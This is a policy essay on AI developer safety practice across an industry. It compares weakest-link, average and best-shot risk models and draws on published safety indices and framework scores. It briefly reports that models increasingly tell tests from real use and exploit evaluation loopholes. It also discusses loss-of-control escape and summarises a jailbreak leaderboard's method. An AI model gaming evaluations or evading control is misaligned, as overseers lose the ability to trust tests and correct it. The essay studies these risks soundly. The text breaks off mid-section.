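# Laggard firms and the spread of safety practice across an industry

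## What a laggard firm is and what the question asks

A laggard is a firm whose safety practice is well below that of most firms in its industry. Examples are a chemical plant that skips the inspections its neighbours carry out and an AI developer that releases a new model after hardly testing it. Inspectors are scarce, so governments must decide whether to send them to the laggards or to other firms. If ten companies develop advanced AI and one is careless, should a government focus on that one or on the other nine?

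There is a decent case for focusing on either the careless company or its nine competitors. The next failure looks most likely at the careless company, and bringing it up to the usual standard means asking it to do only what the other nine already do. But those nine may serve nearly all the users, so a small improvement at each of them could prevent more harm than a large improvement at a company hardly anyone uses. The choice depends on facts about the industry, and specifying them requires a few definitions.

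### Floor, median, spread and exposure

An inspector might score the safety practice of the ten companies from 0 to 10 and get 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The median firm is the one in the middle of the ranking. With ten firms, the middle falls between the fifth and sixth, which both score 6. The floor is the level of the weakest firm still operating, here 1. The spread is how far apart the firms are, described here by the lowest score (1), the median (6) and the highest (9).

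The floor and the median can move separately. If the government raises the careless company from 1 to 5, the floor rises by four points and the median stays at 6. If it instead coaches the three firms at 6 up to 7, the median rises and the floor stays at 1. The floor also rises when the weakest firm shuts down, even though no other firm has become more careful.

Economists use "laggard" more loosely. *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*, by Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, applies the word to the 40% of firms with the lowest productivity. In the example, that would include four companies, one of which has the same score as the median firm. The narrower sense is more useful for safety, and by that definition only the company with a score of 1 is a laggard.

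Ranking firms by how careful they are assumes that carefulness is roughly one quantity. Research on ordinary management gives this some support. In *World Management Survey at 18*, Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) analysed scores for 18 practices at manufacturing firms and found that a firm good at one practice was likely to be good at the others. A single common factor accounted for 47% of the variation. More than half was left over, so an AI developer could well have excellent testing and very poor computer security.

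A firm's score is also no guide to how much damage it could do. That depends on its exposure: how much use, money or dangerous capability passes through the firm, and so how much harm its failure can do. Say the careless company fails ten times as often per user as its competitors. With 1% of the industry's users, it produces about 9% of the failures. With a third of the users, it produces about 83%. (This sum simply adds failures together, which is only one of several possible aggregation rules, the rules by which the care taken by separate firms combines into the safety of the whole industry.)

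### Promises, practice and harm

"Laggard" here refers to what a company does about safety, rather than what it has promised or what harm has resulted. People often call a company careless or careful based on any of these, but they are different things. A developer may publish a policy of testing every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but fail to test the version it sells, or test it too late to act on the result. Whether anyone gets hurt is a separate question.

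Practice is the hardest of the three for an outsider to see. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen have surveyed management practices with colleagues since the early 2000s, using a method designed to avoid flattering answers. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) describes how interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked open questions, such as how they monitored production, rather than yes-or-no questions that would have invited a yes. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing in advance about the firm's results. Even so, when a second interviewer spoke to a manager at another plant of the same firm, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.51, partly because of error and partly because plants within one firm differ. Counting published policies takes far less work but reveals much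 less about what a firm does.

Better practice tends to go with less harm, at least where harm is common enough to measure. Bloom's team scored the management of hospitals in Britain and the United States from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with death rates after heart attacks, adjusted for how ill the patients were. One extra point was associated with a death rate almost half a standard deviation lower. Something else about the better-managed hospitals may explain part of this correlation.

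Severe AI failures are much rarer than heart attacks, so a careless developer can go years without one and look safe. A diligent developer could also keep every promise it made and still release something harmful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

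### Two more candidates

The question "the median firm or the weakest?" leaves out two firms that may matter more than either. One is the largest firm, which has the most users or handles the most money. A mistake there reaches more people than the same mistake elsewhere, so a large firm with good practice can cause more total harm than a small firm with bad practice. The other is the most capable firm, whose models can do things that no other firm's models can do yet. If a model is ever able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the first one will probably come from this firm, and nobody will have had the chance to learn from an earlier firm's mistakes.

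Which of the four firms matters most depends on how harm happens. The weakest firm matters most if one failure anywhere can hurt everybody. The median firm is a good guide if harm adds up from ordinary failures at firms of similar size. The largest firm matters most if harm increases with use, and the most capable if harm comes from new and dangerous abilities.

One company can be several of these at once. In most industries, though, the weakest and the largest are probably different firms. In the management surveys, manufacturers with 100 to 200 employees averaged about 2.7 out of 5, and those with 2,000 to 5,000 averaged about 3.2. Berlingieri and colleagues found that low-productivity firms were younger and smaller than the rest. AI may not follow this pattern, because Bloom and colleagues also found the worst management, on average, at firms whose founder both owned and ran them, and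 founders still run several leading AI companies, though they seldom own them outright. If one developer were the largest, the most capable and the most careless, the question would be largely settled.

### The AI industry's own terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. A business that builds products on another company's model does not count. The frontier keeps moving, so a model that led the field two years ago may be unremarkable now, and a company can drop out of the category without changing anything it does. This makes the category slightly awkward for safety, because a developer just behind the frontier may be selling capabilities that alarmed people a year earlier, with fewer people watching.

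A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Many contain if-then commitments, under which the developer will add specified protections or hold a model back if tests show that it has reached a specified dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. They also report that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Because a framework is a promise, a developer with a good one can still be a laggard in practice.

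Safeguards are the technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests, filters block dangerous questions or answers, and monitoring looks for users who keep trying. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A more careless firm could have treated the same inconclusive result as a pass.

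An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download. Once the model is released, the developer cannot recall it or enforce safeguards on it. Users can run it on their own machines without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix a bad safeguard after release, but the developer of an open-weight model has to take any precautions beforehand.

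### Why firms differ and stay different

Competition does not eliminate large productivity differences between firms that make the same thing. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. About 60 to 80 percent of a plant's lead or lag carries over from one year to the next. Taken at face value, this means a gap takes between sixteen months and three years to halve, which is long enough for an AI developer to release several models.

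Part of the explanation is management, which varies widely in every country and sector that Bloom's team surveyed. A badly managed firm, in their sense, does not track its own performance, has no effective targets and promotes people for long service. Safety can suffer at such a firm even if everyone there cares about it, because a filter might stop working in March and nobody would notice until June. But economists writing on an LSE blog found that management accounted for only 18% of the difference between the best-performing tenth of plants and the worst, about as much as research spending.

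Cost is a more obvious reason. Testing takes staff and computing power and delays the release, and the firm pays for all of it while much of the benefit goes to others. But even practices that pay for themselves spread slowly. In one experiment, researchers from Stanford and the World Bank gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile factories in India, and productivity rose by 18% on average. Several years later, Scur and colleagues report, about half of the new practices were still in use and had spread to other plants belonging to the same firms, but not to other firms. Competitors that don't copy such profitable practices are unlikely to rush to copy a safety test that only costs them money.

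Some firms do not know that they are behind. At the end of the management interviews, managers were asked to rate their own establishment from 1 to 10. They had just discussed its practices in detail for an hour or more, and most still rated it too high. A careless AI developer may sincerely believe that it is about average and assume that warnings about laggards are meant for others.

Other firms know about safer practices but have little to lose by ignoring them. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so if a disaster cost many times its value, other people would bear most of the cost. A start-up with no reputation to protect, or a company about to run out of money, has more reason to gamble than an established firm does. Patient owners can also shield a firm from the results of bad management. Bloom and colleagues make this point about family firms, which often have little debt and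 can carry on for years because the family in effect subsidises them with cheap capital. An AI developer that depends on investors' money or a parent company's profits might have the same protection.

These findings about productivity may not fully apply to safety. In manufacturing, market pressure favours better-run firms. Syverson notes that less productive businesses are more likely to close, and the management surveys found better practices where competition was tougher. Market pressure may work against safety, because a careless developer saves money and releases sooner, and its customers may not notice that it is less safe. *Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) used data from 13 countries and found that the least productive firms catch up more slowly in digital and skill-intensive industries, and AI development is both. But frontier AI developers are few,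 their staff move between them, and each can read what the others publish, which should make good practice easier to copy than it was for the Indian textile firms. On balance, a wide and lasting gap in safety practice seems more likely, but economics alone cannot settle the question.

The next steps are to work out how firms' failures add up, measure how much safety practice varies among AI developers, and check the answer against AI incidents and the experience of finance and cybersecurity. The remaining steps are to examine whether laggards weaken other developers' safety practice and how well laws, insurers and industry norms have improved practice at the weakest firms.

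## Working out how firms' failures add up to industry risk

*Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) retells the economist Jack Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, a low-lying island ringed by dikes. Every citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land, and if the weakest one breaks, the whole island floods. A citizen who builds a stronger dike than the weakest has wasted the extra effort. If Anarchia had an inspector, the inspector should go to the worst dike.

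An AI industry may or may not be like Anarchia. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed that people's contributions to a shared benefit add up, and gave two alternatives. The smallest contribution determines the benefit under the weakest-link rule, as with the dikes, while the largest determines it under the best-shot rule. If ten laboratories are looking for a vaccine, for example, only one needs to succeed.

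Take again the ten companies with safety scores of 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. Say a government can afford either to bring the careless company from 1 up to 5 or to coach the three companies at 6 up to 7. The value of each option depends on the rule:

| Aggregation rule | Industry safety now | Careless company raised to 5 | Three companies raised to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
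| "Weaker link" | 4.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The second row is a compromise in which every contribution counts but low ones count more. Cornes and Hartley (2007) analysed this kind of rule in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*. Their formula is G = (Σ b·gʳ)^(1/r), where each g is one firm's contribution, b is its weight and r controls how much the low contributions dominate. With ten weights of one tenth each, r = 1 gives the ordinary average, and the result approaches the weakest link as r falls towards minus infinity. The table uses r = −1.

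Under the average rule, the programme for the careless company is slightly better value, but only because it improves that company by four points, while the programme for the other companies improves them by a total of three. Under the best-shot rule, both programmes are a waste of money.

### Who makes the effort and who free-rides

The rule also affects how much care firms will take voluntarily. Safety is at least partly a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may therefore supply too little of it. Each firm is then tempted to free-ride, relying on the precautions of others.

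This temptation varies a lot between the rules. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* works through three cases: total effort (the sum counts), weakest link and best shot. Each participant benefits when the system works, pays a cost per unit of effort, and stops when another unit is no longer worth its cost. For example, one firm might stop at 8 units and another, which cares less or finds safety more expensive, might stop at 5.

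Under total effort, the first firm supplies all 8 units. That is already more than the 5 the second firm would have supplied alone, so the second firm supplies none. Best shot gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule, the second firm can't rely on the first firm's effort, because its own effort caps the outcome, and the first firm has no reason to go beyond 5. Both therefore supply 5, the amount the less concerned firm chooses.

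A firm that makes no effort therefore causes different problems in different cases. Under total effort it is a free-rider, and the industry is as safe as its most motivated member chooses to make it. That is still not safe enough, because the motivated firm ignores the benefit to others when it decides how much effort to make. Varian adds that the wrong firm may be doing the work, since another firm might be able to do it more cheaply.

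If firms differ in how costly they find safety, new entrants also make the industry more reliable under total effort but less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Each new firm raises the chance that the industry includes a very good contributor, which matters most under total effort, and a very bad one, which matters most under the weakest-link rule.

When safety depends on firms' total effort, Varian recommends fining whichever firm can prevent failure most cheaply. Such a fine does not work in general when safety depends on the weakest firm, and a court has to set a level of due care and make firms below it pay for the damage.

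On this theory, nobody can free-ride under the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in effort would be much smaller under weakest link than under the ordinary sum, and larger under best shot. Early laboratory games supported this. In Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, players who moved one after another behaved much as the theory predicts under all three rules, but players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal. In Sheremeta (2011), *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, teams of one strong and two weak players competed for a prize. The strong players made most of the effort under best shot, and there was almost no free-riding under weakest link.

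But the weakest-link game has another problem besides free-riding. An industry can get stuck at a low level even if all its members would prefer a higher one. If every other firm supplies 2, the best choice for the remaining firm is also to supply 2. In the two-firm example, any equal level from zero up to 5 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its level alone.

Large groups do get stuck. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber collected results from games in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earnings depend on the lowest number picked. In one version, everybody earns 90 cents if all choose 7. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents, and choosing 1 guarantees a gain of 30 cents. By the fifth round, both players chose 7 in 86% of the 37 pairs, but eight of the ten groups of six and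 all fourteen groups of eight or more had fallen to 1.

In these groups, suspecting that one of the others might play safe was enough to make a player choose low effort, and that suspicion is more reasonable in a larger group. Nobody was free-riding or a laggard by nature. Cartwright and colleagues let one member of a group of four choose first, in public. This helped some groups, but effort stayed low in most. Weber had more success by starting with pairs and gradually adding people until there were twelve. Several of these groups stayed above the minimum if the newcomers had seen how the earlier rounds went, whereas none of the groups that started with twelve did.

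About a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, so the industry is already about as large as the groups that did badly in the experiments. The comparison is loose, because AI companies can talk to each other and the players in these games usually could not. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a weakest-link industry will stay safe on its own.

### The chance of at least one failure

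Effort scores are convenient for comparing rules, but a government is more likely to care about the probability of a disaster. Suppose that nine of the ten companies each have a 0.2% chance of a severe failure in a given year, and the careless one has a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the chance that firm i fails. The product is the chance that every firm gets through the year safely. Here that is 0.998⁹ × 0.95, or about 93.3%, which leaves a 6.7% chance of at least one failure.

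Halving the risk at all nine careful companies reduces the industry's risk to 5.9%. Halving it at the careless company alone reduces the industry's risk to 4.2%, and bringing that company down to the 0.2% of its competitors reduces it to 2.0%. Improving the careless company therefore helps far more than improving the other nine, and it requires no technique that the industry doesn't already use.

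When the probabilities are small, the formula is close to simple addition (nine times 0.2% plus 5% is 6.8%), so improving the nine careful companies would still lower the total, whereas under the weakest-link rule it would achieve nothing. The careless company dominates because its 5% is much larger than the other nine companies' combined 1.8%. A laggard three times as risky as each of the others, at 0.6%, would contribute only a quarter of the total. To match nine equally careful competitors combined, a laggard has to be nine times as risky as each of them. Knowing that an industry has a laggard is therefore less useful than knowing how many times riskier it is and how many other firms there are.

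The formula also treats one failure as just as bad as several, and a failure at a tiny firm as just as bad as one at a huge firm. This is reasonable for an engineered pandemic but a poor way to count bad medical advice.

### Counting use as well as carelessness

For harms of the second sort, the industry's expected harm is the sum of each firm's use multiplied by its harm per use. If the careless company is still 25 times as dangerous as the others, now measured by harm per use, and has 2% of the industry's use, its share of the expected harm is (0.02 × 25) ÷ (0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × 1), or about 34%.

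The nine careful companies now matter more than the careless one, although each of them is far safer. Halving harm per use at the nine removes about 33% of all harm, while halving it at the careless company removes about 17%. Even bringing the careless company up to the usual standard removes only 32%.

This result depends heavily on the careless company's share of use. At just under 4%, the company would cause half of the harm. An AI product can go from 2% to 4% of the market quickly, for example if it is added to a popular phone or office program. A regulator's correct decision to ignore the company could therefore become a mistake within months.

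### How one firm can tip the rest

So far we have treated each firm's risk as independent of what other firms do. Sometimes, though, one firm's carelessness makes another firm's precautions less worthwhile. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with two airlines that must each decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. Airlines at the time did not usually rescreen bags transferred from another carrier. According to the paper, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was checked in at Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection.

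Screening costs an airline c. Without it, a bomb gets onto the airline's own plane at check-in with probability p, and through to the other airline's plane with probability q. An explosion costs L.

If the other airline screens, the first airline can either pay c to screen or accept an expected loss of pL, so it should screen if c < pL.

If the other airline doesn't screen, the first airline faces a loss of qL from transferred bags even after paying for its own screening, so its total expected cost is c + qL. Without screening, its expected cost is pL + (1 − p)qL. The factor (1 − p) is there because a transferred bomb does no further damage to a plane that has already been destroyed. Screening is worthwhile if

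c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL,

which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L.

With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the airline will pay up to 200 for screening if the other airline screens, but only up to 180 if it doesn't. The difference of 20 is the expected loss from cases where both bombs would have gone off, so screening would not have saved the plane. If screening costs 185, each airline will screen only if the other does. If both screen, each pays 185 instead of facing an expected loss of 280, but the first to start faces an expected cost of 285 if the other doesn't follow.

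This effect is stronger when a single failure can spread further. A bag can end up on only one plane, so with ten airlines the lower limit is still about 181. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so with the same p, q and L, the owner of one of ten computers would pay only about 77 for protection if the other nine were unprotected. That figure approaches zero as the network grows.

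Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a follow-up also called *Interdependent Security*, showed how a change by one firm can lead the others to take precautions. In their example of three airlines, screening costs the first two 85 each. The third airline sends them a lot of dangerous baggage, and while it does not screen, each would pay at most 63 for screening. Once an airline association or a government makes the third airline screen, each would pay up to 90, so both screen voluntarily. All three airlines gain, and the third's expected cost falls from 352 to 200. The first two would even profit from paying the third to screen.

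The firm to choose for tipping an industry into safer practice is the one that imposes the most risk on others. Heal and Kunreuther proved that, under certain assumptions, the firms that impose the most risk form the smallest group able to tip the industry, and also the cheapest group to persuade. Persuading a laggard with few connections to other firms would not lead any others to follow.

It is less clear that AI developers are in this position. One developer's disaster could hurt the others if it led governments to restrict the whole industry, and a careful developer might then reasonably doubt that its precautions were worthwhile. But tipping in this model requires that a second disaster add less damage than the first. It also requires the firm to bear enough of the loss to justify spending on safety. If most of the harm falls on the public, pL may be so small for the developer that it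 would not pay for safety whatever its competitors did.

Precautions can also push danger onto others. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar who picks one of n houses at random. If one house displays an alarm, the chance that each of the others is robbed rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). The neighbours then have more reason to buy alarms, but until they do, the burglar still robs one house.

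### Misuse by someone who can choose a model

A person who wants help making a pathogen is in much the same position as the burglar, because if one model refuses, they can try another. The name "weakest target" fits this case well. Economists of computer security have studied a game by that name, and *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* compares it with the older weakest-link and total-effort games.

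The weakest-link rule applies here only to companies whose models are capable enough to help a misuser. Suppose three of the ten companies have such a model, and defeating their safeguards takes 200 hours, 40 hours and 5 hours. The misuser needs 5 hours. Doubling the protection on the best-guarded model changes nothing, but raising the weakest from 5 hours to 40 makes the task eight times as long. Raising it further, from 40 to 100, achieves nothing until the company already at 40 hours improves as well. Safeguards at the seven companies with less capable models don't affect this particular risk.

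Open-weight models make the rule harsher, because the available model with the weakest safeguards may come from a company that has closed and that inspectors can no longer visit.

The weakest-link rule fits misuse only if misusers shop around, know which model is weakest and can get access to it. Many may simply use the chatbot they already have. The security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley have objected that many weak defences are never attacked, because an attack has to be worth the attacker's trouble. Real models differ measurably in how much effort their safeguards take to defeat, and the best evidence would come from a developer tightening its own. If the people it blocks soon turn up at a weaker competitor, the weakest-link rule is right. If most of them give up, misuse depends on how widely each model is used, and the largest developer's safeguards matter more than the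 weakest ones.

### Accidents that grow with use

Careful companies as well as careless ones have accidents, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine or a coding agent deleting a customer's database. Twice as much use should produce roughly twice as many of these accidents, so the right way to work out the industry's risk from them is to add up firms' accident rates, weighted by use. This sum usually depends most on the largest firms and on the industry's ordinary practice.

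*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives for developers to adopt them. This gives some support to the view that ordinary practice has room to improve. However, the incidents could have come either from many firms falling somewhat short or from a few ignoring the methods altogether, so the statement doesn't show whether the median firm or the laggard is to blame.

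Counts of accidents per million uses at each developer would settle the question, if the developers recorded accidents in the same way. The weighted sum would also be the wrong rule if a few enormous accidents caused most of the harm. A company with 2% of the use could still release an agent that spreads a fault through thousands of connected systems, which would be far more harmful than an everyday accident such as damaging one customer's files. Anyone testing the match would therefore need to check what share of total losses comes from the largest few incidents, as well as whether the number of incidents rises with use.

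### Loss of control of the most capable system

Some researchers worry that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe. If only the most advanced system could do this, the outcome would depend on how careful its developer was. The developer's share of AI use would hardly matter, since the system could escape before anyone outside the company had used it.

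*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues, "Racing to the Precipice", in which several competitors race to build a transformative AI system. Each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Choosing a higher level slows the competitor down. The risk to the world depends on the winner's safety level.

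Suppose for simplicity that a firm's speed is its capability minus its safety level. A firm with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.8 has a speed of 0.2. A second firm, with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, has a speed of 0.4, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A third firm, with a capability of 0.2 and a safety level of 0.1, is the most careless, but it does no harm because it comes last. In this model, carelessness matters when it helps a firm win.

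Under Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, by contrast, the industry would be as safe as its most careful firm. This rule fits safety research better. If one developer discovers a reliable way to control advanced systems and publishes it, all the others can use it, though they may not.

The weak point of the match is the assumption that only the leader is dangerous. Any system above a certain level of capability might be able to escape. The leader would then face the danger first and its competitors would follow within months. The formula for at least one failure would apply to all the firms above that level, so the laggard among them would matter again. Loss-of-control incidents involving models well behind the frontier would be evidence for this view. If such incidents kept appearing first in the newest and most capable models, and then stopped as developers learned to prevent them, that would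 favour concentrating on the leader.

### Errors that every firm shares

All the calculations with ten companies assumed that their failures were independent, but they may not be. Developers train models on overlapping data, use similar methods and hire from one another, so an error in something they share could affect all of them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) notes a concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities. It found only six papers that connected the work of AI safety and AI ethics researchers on such collective risks.

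If ten careful companies each have a 0.2% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, there is a 2.0% chance that at least one fails, and it will almost certainly fail alone. If they all depend on the same flawed component, there may be only a 0.2% chance of any failure, but all ten would fail together. The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases. The shared flaw is much worse if customers were counting on switching to another supplier. Banks have run into similar trouble by making the same mistaken bets.

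The most useful place to intervene here is wherever the error comes from, which might be a supplier that trains no frontier models, so none of the four candidate firms matters most. Improving the careless company's safety practice could even make matters slightly worse. If the company adopts the same safety test as everybody else and the test has a blind spot, it replaces its own weakness with one the whole industry shares.

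Outsiders can test for shared errors fairly directly by trying the same attacks on different developers' models. If 5% of attacks succeed against one model and 5% against another, and the successes are independent, about 0.25% should succeed against both. A figure close to 5% would mean the two models have nearly all their weaknesses in common. However, the test would not reveal a weakness that both the developers and the testers had overlooked.

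## Measuring the spread of practice among AI developers

The worked example assigned a safety score to each of its ten companies. Anyone comparing real AI developers has to work out the scores, which means deciding which firms to count, what to score, how to weight the results and which figures to report. Several organisations have now done this, and their results differ partly because they made different choices.

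### Which firms to count

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly chose companies whose models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. On a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+), Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+), the median firm, the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 0.88 (a D-), and Mistral, the only European company, scored lowest with 0.33.

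The previous edition did not grade Mistral. If this edition had also left Mistral out, the lowest score would be DeepSeek's 0.47 and the median would be 1.10, roughly a D. Including Mistral therefore lowers the median by a fifth without any change in how companies behave.

A list can also leave out the weakest firms by design. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after promising one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper also names eight developers that had published nothing. Six of them, including Mistral and Z.ai, had made the same promise, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Giving all eight a zero lowers the minimum score from 8% to 0% and the median from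 18% to 10.5%. Including them seems fairer when the aim is to find laggards, because laggards are the firms most likely to publish nothing.

Which developers a study should cover depends on the harm. A study of misuse should cover every sufficiently capable developer, a study of everyday accidents should cover the developers of the most widely used products, and a study of loss of control should cover perhaps only the two or three most capable developers. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Institute drew up its list, and the Institute kept DeepSeek on the list for only one more edition. Dropping DeepSeek would make sense in a study of loss of control, but not in a study of misuse if people were still downloading its models.

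### What to score

AI developers' written promises are the easiest to score because anyone can read them. Stelling and colleagues marked each company's safety framework on 65 criteria, such as whether the company defines how much risk it will accept, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". They warn that a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing those results.

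The Institute's 37 indicators cover more than promises and fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators closely reflect safety practice, such as whether independent experts can test a model before release. Others reflect it less directly, such as whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reject that statement and still test its models thoroughly.

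Most of the Institute's evidence is public, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The Institute admits that this makes a secretive company hard to distinguish from a careless one. It also could not assess how well the companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The gap is serious because a thief who copies a model gets it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

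Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies choose to publish, but a test that scores only how often a model refuses harmful requests would give a perfect mark to one that refused every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that deals with this by also giving credit for answering harmless requests on the same subjects.

A test can also be too easy. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, graded 39 systems on ordinary harmful requests and again on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Thirty-five got a lower grade on jailbreaks. Ordinary requests are a reasonable test of what a curious teenager might see, but they are not a reasonable test of what someone determined to misuse a system could get from it.

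### How to weight the scores

The Institute's seven reviewers each graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a good result in one domain can make up for a bad one in another. Z.ai, for instance, got Fs for risk assessment, existential safety and governance, but a C- for current harms and a D for information sharing helped raise its overall grade to D-.

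If a failure in any one domain could cause a disaster, each firm's lowest grade would be a better guide than its average. On that basis, six of the nine firms get an F, including the median firm. Anthropic and OpenAI do best, with a D+ each, followed by Google DeepMind with a D.

These lowest grades all include existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities. The Future of Life Institute says on its website that no company scores above C- in this domain. That is true, but the best grade on the scorecard is lower still, a D+.

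If harm grows with use, the average should also weight each firm by its share of use. The nine companies' simple average grade is 1.27. Suppose, for illustration, that the top three had 80% of all use, split evenly, and the other six shared the rest. The weighted average would then be 2.0, a C, and most users would be with developers that score well above the typical one.

### Which figures to report

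An average on its own can hide a laggard. Adding the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, doesn't solve the problem, because an unusually careful firm can raise it as much as an unusually careless one. Four firms with scores of 1, 5, 5 and 5 have the same standard deviation as four with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 9. Reporting the lowest, median and highest scores distinguishes the two groups.

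In the Institute's index, the worst firm scores 0.33, the median firm 0.88 and the best 2.66. The median is only 0.55 points above the worst but 1.78 below the best. Stelling and colleagues' figures of 8%, 18% and 34% show a milder version of the same pattern. On paper, the AI industry looks more like a few leaders and many weak firms than like nine careful firms and one careless one. If a laggard is a firm that scores well below most others, the index hardly has one, because most of the others are weak too.

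The scale may explain part of this, since no firm can score below zero and reviewers therefore cannot show that one failing company is much worse than another. Even so, a government that brought Mistral up to the median firm's level would have raised its grade only to a D-.

### How much firms could gain by copying

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a firm would get by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice found at any competitor. Suppose one firm scores 80% for testing and 10% for security, while another scores 20% for testing and 60% for security. They average 45% and 40%, but a firm that copied the better practice in each area would score 70%.

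For the twelve frameworks, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The 36 points between the median and the ceiling represent practices that some company has committed to and the typical company has not. The 46 points above the ceiling represent practices that no company has fully committed to. The balance between the two varies by subject:

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling | Exists but typical firm lacks it | No firm has it |
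|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |

Laggards have the most to copy in governance. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. An inspector could ask all laggards to appoint one, and they could hardly claim that this was impossible. Cohere was one of only four companies to score above zero on this measure, although it came last overall.

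Companies can't close other gaps by copying a competitor. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Pressure on the laggards alone would achieve little here, because somebody needs to develop a better practice first. The best firms could also improve by copying, since Anthropic's 34% is 20 points below the ceiling.

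The ceiling is probably somewhat too high. It takes the best of twelve marks on every criterion, so it is likely to include overgenerous marks, and adding more companies to the study can only raise it. Some practices may also be hard to combine. More importantly, the ceiling measures promises, so a laggard could quickly get close to 54% by combining paragraphs copied from its competitors, without making any model safer.

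### Testing the safeguards

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether safeguards work. Their organisation, the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks against four developers' flagship models in July 2026. It made 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

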